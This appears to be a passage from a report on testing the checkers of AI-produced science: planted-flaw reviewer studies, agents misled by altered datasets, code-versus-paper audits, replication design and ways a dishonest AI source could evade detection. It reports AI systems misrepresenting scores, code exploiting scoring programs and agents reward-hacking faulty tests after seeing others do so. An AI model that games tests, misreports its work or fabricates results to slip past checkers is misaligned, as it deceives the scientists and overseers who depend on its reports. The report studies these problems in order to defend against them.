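Carlisle's audit could not show how many false trials it had missed, because nobody had an independent record of which ones were false. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a piece of research and giving it to a checker who doesn't know where the flaw is. Because the experimenter knows the right answer, the test can measure both the detection rate, which is the share of planted flaws the checker finds, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound work the checker rejects.

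A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a checker who rejects everything finds every flaw. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in recent survey papers about AI did not exist. A second audit, which used the papers' source files, found a rate of about 0.14%. The 17% came from how the first audit extracted and classified the references.

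### Human reviewers

Medical journals ran such experiments on their own reviewers long before AI could review papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. They divided the reviewers at random into five groups, which differed in whether they saw the authors' names, whether they had to sign their reports and whether they knew they were in a study. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight weaknesses on average, and the groups did not differ significantly.

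Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment in 2008. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they asked 607 reviewers to assess three reports of randomised trials, each with nine major errors added. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on scholarly publishing, mentions five minor errors as well. It reports that 418 to 522 reviewers examined each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%.

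If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a given error and work independently, all three will miss it about a third of the time (0.7³ = 34%). Training does not seem to help much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. The detection figures may slightly understate reviewers' ability to find errors, because a reviewer who has already found two fatal flaws has little reason to look for a third.

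### Research agents and altered data

An honest AI system can still pass on false data that somebody else made. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, three AI agents that can find data online, analyse them and write up the findings. The tests covered five topics: immigration and fertility in Europe, discrimination in hiring, traffic stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation.

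For each topic, one researcher prepared two altered datasets that pushed the conclusion in opposite directions. Another researcher independently wrote three sets of instructions for the agents. These ranged from a single neutral sentence to a request for critical analysis, and none mentioned a dataset. To prevent anyone else from downloading the altered data, the researchers stored it in private repositories that looked public to the agents. They ran every combination five times, for a total of 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 450 runs.

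The agent reported the false finding without any caveat in 223 runs (49.56%) and with reservations in another 44. It flagged a problem with the data in only 27 runs (6%), and in 23 of those it attributed the problem to error rather than manipulation. Falsehoods in either direction deceived the agents about equally often. Gemini accepted the false finding without caveat in 62% of its runs, Claude in 55% and Codex in 31%.

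Asking for critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%. Better recognition of the altered data doesn't explain the drop, since the agents flagged it in 3% of runs with the neutral sentence and 6% with the critical request, a difference that chance could explain. More often, they never downloaded the altered dataset, or dropped it because it didn't suit the requested method. Some agents made the false data look more credible. One described an altered dataset as preregistered, meaning that researchers had published their plan before collecting the data, although nothing in the dataset indicated this. Others had both the genuine and the altered version, and criticised the methods behind the genuine one.

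Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 trials to compare three conditions, with 150 runs each. In the first, the agents again received only the neutral sentence. In the second, they were also told to act as rigorous and sceptical scientists. In the third, they had to audit the provenance of each dataset as well. The audit had five parts:

- look for credible papers that use the dataset;
- look at downloads and other signs of use;
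- run simple statistical checks;
- compare the dataset with others on the same subject;
- consider whether somebody might have manipulated it.

With the sceptical persona, 16.67% of runs ended in a false finding without a caveat, and detection rose to 30.67%. With the audit, no runs ended that way, and detection rose to 77.33%. In 8.67% of the audited runs, false results still got through with a caveat or partial detection. The best predictor of detection was inconsistency with other datasets on the same subject, followed by simple statistical anomalies such as impossible values. The audit also led to advice against using genuine datasets in three cases, a false-alarm rate of 2%, because of real oddities in those data.

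The agents in this experiment were honest and were auditing an outsider's data. If an AI invented the 240 wells in the fibrosis package, the checker would have to audit them with a different system. The strongest signal would also be only partly available. Many laboratories have measured collagen in untreated lung cells, so implausible control wells might stand out, but nobody else has tested the new compound, so the checker would have nothing to compare the 40% reduction with. The forensic tests showed that a careful fabricator can avoid statistical anomalies.

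The five topics were all social questions on which researchers disagree to some extent, and all the datasets were tables. Gyevnár and colleagues think agents may have firmer prior knowledge in medicine and the natural sciences, which would make them harder to mislead. They also think a well-made false dataset in those fields might be harder to spot.

### AI systems as reviewers

In 2025 AI models were poor at finding errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 91 errors in 83 published papers. The errors were real, not planted, and the papers' authors had confirmed them. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), no model found more than 21.1% of them, and at most 6.1% of the errors a model reported matched a listed one. Some of the other reported errors may have been right, since nobody had listed every error in the papers. The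 models also rarely found the same error when they read a paper again.

Newer models do much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT. A single request to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them. The company's Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into segments and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. The jump from 21.1% exaggerates the progress, because the new test covered only one kind of error and was graded less strictly, accepting any logically equivalent description of the error. The tool also makes mistakes. Authors could try it before submitting to two computer science conferences, and only 56% and 65% of survey respondents said that its comments were mostly or entirely factual.

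The newest benchmark again uses planted errors, but also measures false alarms. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from a changed sign in an equation to a cited study with its conclusion reversed. The best of twelve systems found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about unaltered copies of the papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

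The instructions mattered nearly as much as the model. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, Claude Code found 29% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions it found 61%, partly because it then wrote small programs to check the numbers. It could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and it found only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built to open the cited papers every time, found 47% of them.

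Missing information is harder to notice than wrong information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. One was a statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that there might be others. In the fibrosis package, the equivalent omission would be assays that the AI ran but did not report.

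Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. With that many comments, a human would still have a lot of work to do.

AI reviewers may be worse at spotting fabrication than at spotting errors. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites FabScore, an audit of AI-generated papers in which AI reviewers overlooked 86.2% of the fabricated claims. A fabricated result can be consistent with the rest of the paper, so a reviewer who sees only the paper may have no evidence of the fabrication.

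Yang and colleagues therefore gave their auditors the code and logs as well as the report. They prepared 16 project folders, nine sound and seven defective. In each of three attempts, OpenAI's Codex classified all 16 correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet missed the same defect, a calculation that divided by the wrong sample size. Because only seven folders were defective, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auditors on machine-learning studies that it had deliberately corrupted. The best auditor did clearly better than chance and located the flaw about half the time.

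There is less evidence on how AI reviewers compare with human ones. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a study in which 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human review 48.2% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported. This suggests AI reviews are worth having, but it doesn't show how many serious flaws either kind of reviewer missed.

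### Papers that do not match their code

Researchers at Google looked for flaws that arise on their own, rather than planting them, in cases where the checker can find the right answer by rerunning code or looking something up. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers that five automated research systems had written about computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud servers. Their standard for the audit, Chain-of-Evidence, requires every claim to have a recorded chain of evidence that actually supports it, as Meng and Pfister (2026) explain in *Science One Framework*.

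The audit has four checks. It reruns the submitted code to see whether it reproduces the paper's score, and looks up every reference in scholarly databases. AI judges then read the code to see whether it breaks the task's rules, for example by exploiting the scoring program, and whether it matches the paper's methods section.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
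|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Many of the failures had mundane causes. AutoResearchClaw wrote its papers without access to the logic of the final code, so it made up names and descriptions for the algorithms. AI Scientist-v2 often reported the best score from any stage of a project, even if it came from different code. One of its papers gave a score of 25.39 when the submitted solution had scored 22.79, which would be misconduct if a human did it knowingly.

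ScientistOne is Google's own system, built to meet the standard that the audit measures, so its lead is unsurprising. The figures for AI Scientist-v2 in the third and last columns are unfair to it because its design was poorly suited to the tasks, and Meng and colleagues advise leaving it out of those comparisons. The AI judges were also not fully reliable. Only two of the five flagged a DeepScientist paper whose code exploited the scoring program, so the table lists the paper as clean.

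Rerunning the code and looking up the references are useful checks on a dishonest source because neither relies on what the source claims. ScientistOne's internal records are weaker evidence. They link nearly every number in its papers to a line in an experimental log, which helps only if the AI cannot alter the log.

### Testing the checker with a sound case

An AI checker can be tested on results whose flaws are already known, much as a laboratory calibrates a balance by weighing an object of known mass. In a small test described in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), the chemist Olga Lavinda gave ChatGPT six versions of the results of a student experiment, the synthesis of adipic acid from cyclohexene. One version was sound, and the other five each had one main deviation, such as a yield above 100%. Lavinda first asked ChatGPT in neutral terms to evaluate the results, then told it that a teaching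 assistant thought something was wrong with them, and finally asked for a line-by-line check.

ChatGPT found three of the five deviations at first and all five after the remark about the teaching assistant. The line-by-line check found nothing new. But once ChatGPT had reason to expect a fault, it also doubted the sound version. It called the melting point "almost too good" for the yield, although a reaction can easily give a modest amount of pure product. Testing only the flawed version would have missed this drawback of the follow-up questions.

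ChatGPT could also find a fault without correcting the result. One altered version gave 2.75 litres of cyclohexene instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT first accepted the larger volume, decided that another ingredient must have limited the reaction, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. It later noticed the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%, although the correct figure was 55.5%.

Each version was run once, with an unidentified model, and only Lavinda judged the answers, so the counts are weak evidence of how often models make such mistakes. But the method is easy to copy. Before asking an AI to check the fibrosis spreadsheet, a laboratory could test the AI on one of the laboratory's own genuine spreadsheets and a copy with one altered value.

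### Whether an AI checker is independent

A second AI, like a second Lean kernel, helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Litvak's results allow a rough test. If the eleven systems in the ranking had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would be the product of their miss rates, about 1 in 6,500. We would then expect no such errors among the 100, but seven were missed by every system. All the systems were weak at noticing omissions, so a twelfth of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

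The agents that audited altered datasets for Gyevnár and colleagues overlapped less in what they missed. Counting a dataset as flagged if any of the three agents flagged it raised detection from 77% to 96%, so systems from different developers catch some of each other's misses. Copies of one model help less because they share their training and any dishonest tendency that came with it. A source that can use the checker's model could also practice evading it, as it could with the forensic tests.

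AI agents can also influence one another directly. In 17 experiments, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, or they could cheat by writing code to get past it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked in teams and could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

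In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Although nearly all of these cheats were marked as rejected, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

These agents were writing code, not judging other agents' results, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI checkers. The one agent that checked others' work did very well, though it was looking for a fairly obvious kind of cheating. The risk is greater when a checker works alongside the source and sees which of the source's shortcuts others have accepted.

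Vaid also found some support for giving the checker a fresh start. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. A checker should therefore probably start in a new session and see the artefact without the source's commentary. Yang and colleagues found no detectable effect from showing auditors a summary by the AI that had done the work, but their 16 folders were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

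### How far the results carry over

The choice of planted flaws largely determines the score. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models found nearly all of them, and only a harder set revealed differences between the models. Nobody knows how closely either set resembles the errors in real papers.

An average detection rate is the wrong figure to use for a dishonest source, because the source can choose the kinds of errors that are least likely to be caught. With detailed instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 61% of the astrophysics errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, including 80% of the numerical errors but only 18% of the citation errors. A source that knew these rates could misrepresent a cited study instead of altering a number.

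Most planted flaws are also in otherwise honest work, so the surrounding text or data can contradict them. For example, a number changed in the abstract no longer matches the results section. An AI that writes the whole package can make its false number match everywhere, which removes the clue a reviewer would have used.

Finally, auditors in these experiments often expect a flaw. ChatGPT found more of Lavinda's deviations after it was given a hint, and in the successful audit of altered datasets, the agents were told to consider manipulation. In ordinary use, most datasets are sound. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 datasets are false and that the audit keeps its detection rate of 77% and its false-alarm rate of 2%. It would flag about 8 false datasets and 20 sound ones. After many false alarms, people may stop investigating flagged datasets properly.

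A laboratory could test its checkers by occasionally slipping an altered dataset into their normal work without telling them, as Godlee and colleagues did with one of their groups. It would have to keep a record of the altered datasets and remove them before anyone used the results. An AI checker might still recognise the planted cases and check them more carefully, since the models that UK AISI examined could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked.

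## Repeating the experiment in an independent laboratory

An audit only covers material that the source supplied, however good the checker is at finding flaws. A replication repeats a study with new data, so it doesn't need that material, provided the source isn't involved in the new experiment.

### What makes a repeat independent

An AI that controls any part of the new experiment may be able to reproduce its false result. If it orders the fibrosis compound, the vial could contain nintedanib, a drug already prescribed for lung fibrosis. If it picks the control cells, it can choose a batch that makes unusually large amounts of collagen, which makes the treated cells look better by comparison. If it decides which wells were faulty, it can discard the ones that contradict its claim. An analysis script that it wrote can also discard them, less visibly. The checker therefore has to choose the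 laboratory, the reagents (the cells, chemicals and antibodies), the controls, the rules for excluding wells and the analysis. The laboratory also should not give its readings to the model that proposed the compound.

It is difficult for a laboratory to work completely independently of the source, because published methods leave so much out. Between 2013 and 2020 the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues) reports that none of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail to repeat without asking the original authors for more information. For 136 experiments the team also had to ask the original authors for cells, antibodies or other materials that it could not get from a supplier or repository.

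A dishonest AI could exploit this dependence. It could write a recipe too vague to repeat, or answer the laboratory's questions with an instruction that produces the effect by itself, such as using so much solvent that the cells slow down. The laboratory can detect such an effect by treating every sample the same way, including samples of inactive compounds, because a solvent that lowers collagen will lower it in those samples too. The AI should answer all questions in writing before the experiment begins and have no input after that.

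### Designing the test

For the fibrosis compound, the work could go as follows:

1. The checker writes down the dose, the outcome, the smallest reduction in collagen that counts as success, the rules for excluding wells and the full analysis, and lodges the document with somebody else.
2. A chemist whom the AI did not choose makes the compound and confirms its identity and purity.
3. Someone outside the laboratory puts all the samples in identical tubes, labels them with random codes and keeps the key.
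4. The same person adds coded tubes of a drug known to lower collagen and of similar-looking molecules known not to.
5. The laboratory measures collagen by two methods that rely on different physical principles.
6. The laboratory completes the analysis and hands over the results before anyone reveals the codes.

Fixing the criteria before the experiment limits the excuses people can make for a failure. In the cancer project, reviewers had to approve each protocol before the experiment began. In the protocol on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, the team planned to use substitutes for the original cell lines it could not obtain, and the reviewers raised no concerns about them. When the repeat found no significant effect, reviewers suggested that the substitutes were the reason and wanted the team to call the result inconclusive. They may have been right, but only a further experiment could show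 it. An AI can generate any number of such explanations. The checker should ask it beforehand under what conditions the effect ought to disappear, and treat any later explanation as a new claim.

The criteria also determine how large the experiment must be. Suppose collagen output varies between donors with a standard deviation of 40% of the average, and the laboratory compares treated cells from one group of donors with untreated cells from another. The laboratory needs about 16 donors per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. If the true reduction is 20%, an experiment of that size will detect it only 29% of the time, and the laboratory would need about 63 donors per group for the same 80% chance. A checker who bases the size on an exaggerated claim may therefore miss a smaller real effect, so it is safer to base it on the smallest reduction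 that would be medically useful. Extra wells cannot replace extra donors, because 240 wells of cells from one person only show how that person's cells respond.

The chemist needs several techniques to confirm that the compound is the right one. Mass spectrometry measures the molecule's mass, nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shows how its atoms are connected, and chromatography separates it from impurities. In their ordinary forms, these techniques cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, which may act quite differently in the body, so the chemist needs a special separation to tell the two apart. A trace of a potent impurity can also cause the whole effect. Making the compound by two different routes helps to rule this out, since the routes usually leave different impurities.

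The second measurement method guards against compounds that interfere with the first. Many collagen assays measure colour or fluorescence, so a compound that absorbs light could lower the reading without reducing the amount of collagen. Mass spectrometry can instead measure hydroxyproline, an amino acid found mostly in collagen.

CACHE, a series of contests in finding molecules that bind to a chosen protein, applies the same principle. Its main test detects changes in reflected light when a molecule attaches to protein on a surface. In the first contest, at least one compound from every series that CACHE confirmed also passed a different kind of test, such as NMR or X-ray analysis, at a concentration where it dissolved fully and did not clump. This matters because clumps can stick to many proteins and look like genuine binding. The organisers also checked at least one compound from each series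 against an unrelated protein. One team's paper on the contest, *Cache*, calls the quality of the team's binders uncertain because a different kind of test had only partly confirmed one of them.

### Ruling out luck

With coded samples, the checker can calculate how often luck alone would produce a good result. Suppose the AI supplies the original compound and four variants, and the panel consists of these five and 15 inactive compounds. (The tubes of the known drug are extra and don't enter the ranking.) The laboratory ranks the 20 samples by how much they lower collagen. The number of ways to choose five samples out of 20 is

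20! / (5! × 15!) = 15,504

If the AI's five compounds do nothing, any five of the 20 samples are equally likely to fill the top five places. The chance that all five of the AI's compounds rank there by luck is 1 in 15,504. The chance that at least four do is about 1 in 204, and the chance that at least three do is about 7%, which is too high for three to count as success. A single compound tested among 20 samples has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first by luck, but a 1 in 8,000 chance of doing so in three independent laboratories.

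The test works only if nobody who could influence the result knows which samples contain the AI's compounds. If the AI's compounds are yellow and the others are white, or if the AI's compounds are all at the edge of the plate, the laboratory may be able to guess which are which. Whoever prepares the samples should therefore match them in appearance and place them in random positions.

The calculation rules out luck but not other explanations. If the five variants poisoned the cells, they would also take the top five places, because dying cells make little collagen. The laboratory therefore also needs to count the living cells and measure an unrelated protein. If the known drug has no effect, the assay has not worked properly, and its results are not evidence for or against the AI's compounds.

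### Testing the mechanism

A coded panel can confirm that the compound lowers collagen without showing how. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the cancer project's main report, notes that a finding can be replicable and still invalid, since the original experiment and all its repeats may share a flaw. The mechanism also matters in practice, because if the compound really acts on an enzyme that the heart needs, doctors who believe the AI's account may monitor the wrong organ.

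The claim is that the compound works by blocking one particular enzyme. Four interventions can test it:

| Intervention | If the claim is right | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the enzyme's gene from the cells | The compound has no further effect | A remaining effect must come from another target |
| Put the gene back | The compound works again | Shows that the gene editing did not simply damage the cells |
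| Replace the enzyme with a working mutant that the compound cannot block | Collagen stays normal despite the compound | Separates blocking the enzyme from everything else the compound does |
| Block the enzyme with a chemically unrelated compound | Collagen falls in a similar way | Two unrelated compounds are unlikely to share the same side effects |

Removing the gene can give a misleading result. If cells without the enzyme make almost no collagen, the compound has little left to reduce and will appear to have no effect, whatever its target is. The resistant mutant avoids this problem because its cells still make collagen at the normal rate. It is probably the most convincing of the four tests, but finding a mutation that blocks the compound without disabling the enzyme can take a long time.

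The checker has to choose the unrelated compound, because an AI that knew the true target could recommend a second compound that also acts on it. The two compounds would then give matching results even though the AI had named the wrong target.

### How often human findings replicate

Scientific results often fail to replicate, even though most scientists are not trying to deceive anyone. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology completed 50 of its 193 planned experiments, covering 158 effects from 23 papers. For effects originally reported as positive, the median size in the repeats was 85% smaller. Of the 97 positive effects that came with a significance test, 43% were again significant in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the repeats had been statistically consistent with the originals. The project also counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three of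 five criteria, which 40% of the positive effects did, as did 80% of the only 15 null effects (those where the original experiment had found nothing). The completed experiments may not be typical of the 193 planned.

Drug companies had reported even lower figures, 25% at Bayer and 11% at Amgen, but released very little information about the studies that failed. Skipping replication can lead to failed clinical trials. The ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, in a type of mouse in which earlier research had found benefits. None of them worked, and eight also failed in clinical trials that involved thousands of people.

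In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which released its results in 2025, more than 50 research teams repeated experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers. The initiative aimed to have three laboratories repeat each experiment, which made its conclusions less dependent on any single laboratory. The experiments used three common methods: a test of cell metabolism, a measurement of gene activity and a maze test of anxiety in rodents. The organisers accepted 97 repeats of 47 experiments as valid. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion.

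The largest recent survey comes from SCORE, a programme on the credibility of the social and behavioural sciences funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues report repeats of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The typical repeat was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but only 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning that repeating them gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats.

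They also applied 13 definitions of success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original data with the new data, which counts the original result as evidence for itself. A checker who distrusts the source should judge the new data alone.

According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), other SCORE teams reanalysed the original data from 143 papers and got the reported result exactly for 54% and at least approximately for 74%. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts per paper each chose their own reasonable method, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion. The programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a successful rerun of the fibrosis script may be only weak evidence that an experiment on fresh cells will give the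 same result.

Because honest results also often fail to replicate, a failed repeat is weak evidence of fabrication. Suppose half of an honest source's positive claims fail to replicate, while 95% of fabricated claims do. If the checker initially puts the chance of fabrication at 20%, a failed repeat raises it only to about 32%. The checker can reject the compound without knowing why the repeat failed, but the reason matters more when deciding whether to keep using the AI.

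A source that fabricates one result in ten would be especially hard to catch. Its claims would fail to replicate 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% for an honest source, and a checker would need nearly 1,000 replications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Dishonesty would be easier to detect if the original experiments were more reliable. If only 10% of honest claims failed, about 120 replications would be enough.

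### Scoring a source on answers it cannot have seen

A checker can also judge a source by its record, provided the source could not have looked up the answers. The best-known contest that works this way is CASP, which tests predictions of protein structure. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet published, teams submit predictions, and assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. *CACHE (Critical Assessment of Computational Hit-finding Experiments)* (Ackloo, Al-awar and colleagues, 2022) presents its contest as an attempt to do for drug discovery what CASP did for protein structure. Mathematicians used a similar method in February 2026 for the First Proof challenge, a set of ten unpublished research problems. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the company's own system, Aletheia, did best, solving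 six in a week.

CACHE offers a stronger guarantee than secrecy because usually nobody knows whether a chosen molecule binds until a laboratory tests it. Each team names up to 100 molecules from a supplier's catalogue, and the organisers buy and test them. A team with at least one promising molecule can then pick up to 50 closely related molecules for a second round. If several of these also bind, the first success was probably not a fluke. In the second contest, CACHE published the first-round measurements but withheld the molecules' structures until the second round ended.

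The scores have been low. In the second contest, teams chose 1,957 compounds, and the organisers confirmed that 0.7% of them bound to the target. In the third, 23 groups submitted 1,739 candidates. More than 85% of these compounds were chemically new, but *CACHE Challenge #3* (2025) found that the best confirmed ones resembled compounds that other researchers had published. An AI that claims that all five of its molecules bind to a new target is claiming far more than these teams achieved. Newer systems may do better, so the claim should be compared with results from a recent contest. Testing so many compounds is expensive, but *Targeting the RNA-Binding Site of SARS-CoV‑2 NSP13 by FRASE-bot*, by one of the competing teams, considers the cost justified because the data are free of the biases in retrospective studies.

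An AI with a good track record could still give dishonest results if it can tell when the stakes have changed. The same objection applies to the 200 compounds whose effects were already known. A good record therefore shows that the AI is competent but not that it is honest, though a poor record is still a good reason for doubt.

The checker can weaken this objection by hiding the scoring questions in ordinary work, much as Goldwasser and colleagues do in their protocol with known answers. Suppose a laboratory already has unpublished answers to a fifth of the questions it asks. An AI that falsifies ten answers then has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping detection, but the chance rises to 80% if it falsifies only one. The most important question may also be impossible to disguise, because a request to choose the compound for a trial in 300 patients doesn't look like routine work.

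### The backlog of untested ideas

Laboratories can't test everything that AI systems propose. *Conjecture Machines*, an article for which Google DeepMind interviewed ten of its researchers and engineers in July 2026, argues that AI has made hypotheses abundant and relatively cheap to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. Many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities. Robots can help in some fields, but cells still need time to grow and reactions need time to finish.

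A survey of 637 scientists supports this account. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found that AI saved respondents nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. But Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may have included too many frequent users of AI.

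Automated laboratories are the usual proposal for clearing the backlog. DeepMind recommends public investment in them and renting out bench space in existing facilities. It notes that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that current systems mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. Automation also makes a test no longer independent if the AI that proposed a compound runs the robots that test it.

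A laboratory can save effort by testing in stages. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 candidate compounds work, and a quick coded assay passes 90% of the good compounds and 10% of the bad ones. After one round, 45 good and 95 bad compounds remain. A second assay with unrelated errors leaves about 40 good compounds and 10 bad ones. The laboratory has then run 1,140 quick assays and needs the full design for only about 50 compounds.

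### Choosing at random or by the AI's ranking

A laboratory often cannot run even one quick assay on every candidate, so it has to choose which ones to test. The AI that proposed the candidates can rank them, but it then controls which of its claims the laboratory checks. Choosing at random removes that control but wastes most of the laboratory's effort.

Suppose the laboratory can test 50 of the 1,000 compounds, and its tests are accurate. If it picks them at random, it will find two or three that work, on average. If the AI is the informative kind of source from the earlier example, it endorses 140 compounds, 45 of which work, and the laboratory will find about 16 by testing 50 of the 140. A dishonest AI could endorse only compounds that don't work, so that the laboratory finds none that do.

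Laboratories will probably not accept a purely random choice of what to test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that scientists are unlikely to test AI-generated hypotheses without enough reason to expect a finding. The AI's choices can also be better than an expert's, as in a small comparison of liver fibrosis drugs that DeepMind describes.

Human experts could do the ranking instead. In SCORE, groups of people predicted with 76–78% accuracy whether published claims would replicate, whereas none of three automated methods was consistently effective. But the claims came from social science papers, and experts may do worse with unfamiliar molecules.

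A reasonable compromise is to test mostly compounds the AI endorsed, plus a random sample of those it rejected. With 40 tests on endorsed compounds and ten on rejected ones, the laboratory finds about 13 good compounds instead of 16, but it can also check whether the AI is withholding good ones. If the AI is honest, only 5 of its 860 rejected compounds work, so the laboratory should find about 0.6 good ones on average in 100 tests of rejected compounds, spread over ten similar lists. If the AI moves 25 good compounds per list into the rejected group, the laboratory should find about three.

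The sample can reveal that an AI is withholding many good compounds, but it is unlikely to catch the loss of a particular one. If the AI rejects only the best compound on a list, ten random tests have about a 1% chance of including it.

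## AI-supplied findings that have been put to the test

Laboratories have tested some of the drugs, mechanisms and materials that AI systems have proposed, and one AI-designed drug for lung fibrosis has been given to patients. Nobody has reported that any of these systems tried to mislead its users, so the cases show how often AI systems are wrong when they appear to be honest. The cases are still useful for guarding against dishonesty, because each left something unchecked that a dishonest system could have exploited.

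| System and finding | Who tested it | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist: how a kind of bacterial DNA spreads | Microbiologists who already knew the answer | Whether the top-ranked hypothesis matched theirs |
| Co-Scientist: drugs for leukaemia | The developer, Google, and its research partners | Effects on leukaemia cells in a dish |
| Co-Scientist: targets for liver fibrosis | A Stanford laboratory, with Google co-authors | Scarring in tiny lab-grown livers |
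| Robin: a drug for macular degeneration | The developer, FutureHouse | How many beads retinal cells swallowed |
| Kosmos: research reports | Outside scientists, for the developer | Whether 102 statements were correct |
| A-Lab: new inorganic materials | The system itself, then outside chemists | X-ray diffraction patterns |
| Rentosertib: a drug for lung fibrosis | The developer, Insilico Medicine | Lung capacity and side effects in 71 patients |

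### A mechanism that was known but unpublished

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, built on Gemini models, that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its best-known test concerned cf-PICIs, stretches of bacterial DNA that travel between bacteria inside a virus-like shell. They build the shell themselves but need a tail to get into a new cell. After years of work, microbiologists had found that cf-PICIs reach different species of bacteria by taking tails from a variety of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the same mechanism.

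The researchers had not yet published their answer, so the test resembles the CASP contest for predicting protein structures. According to Horizons' *Large language models*, they were withholding the result because of a pending patent, and they gave the system only their research question, introduction and reference list. One of them, José Penadés, was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer.

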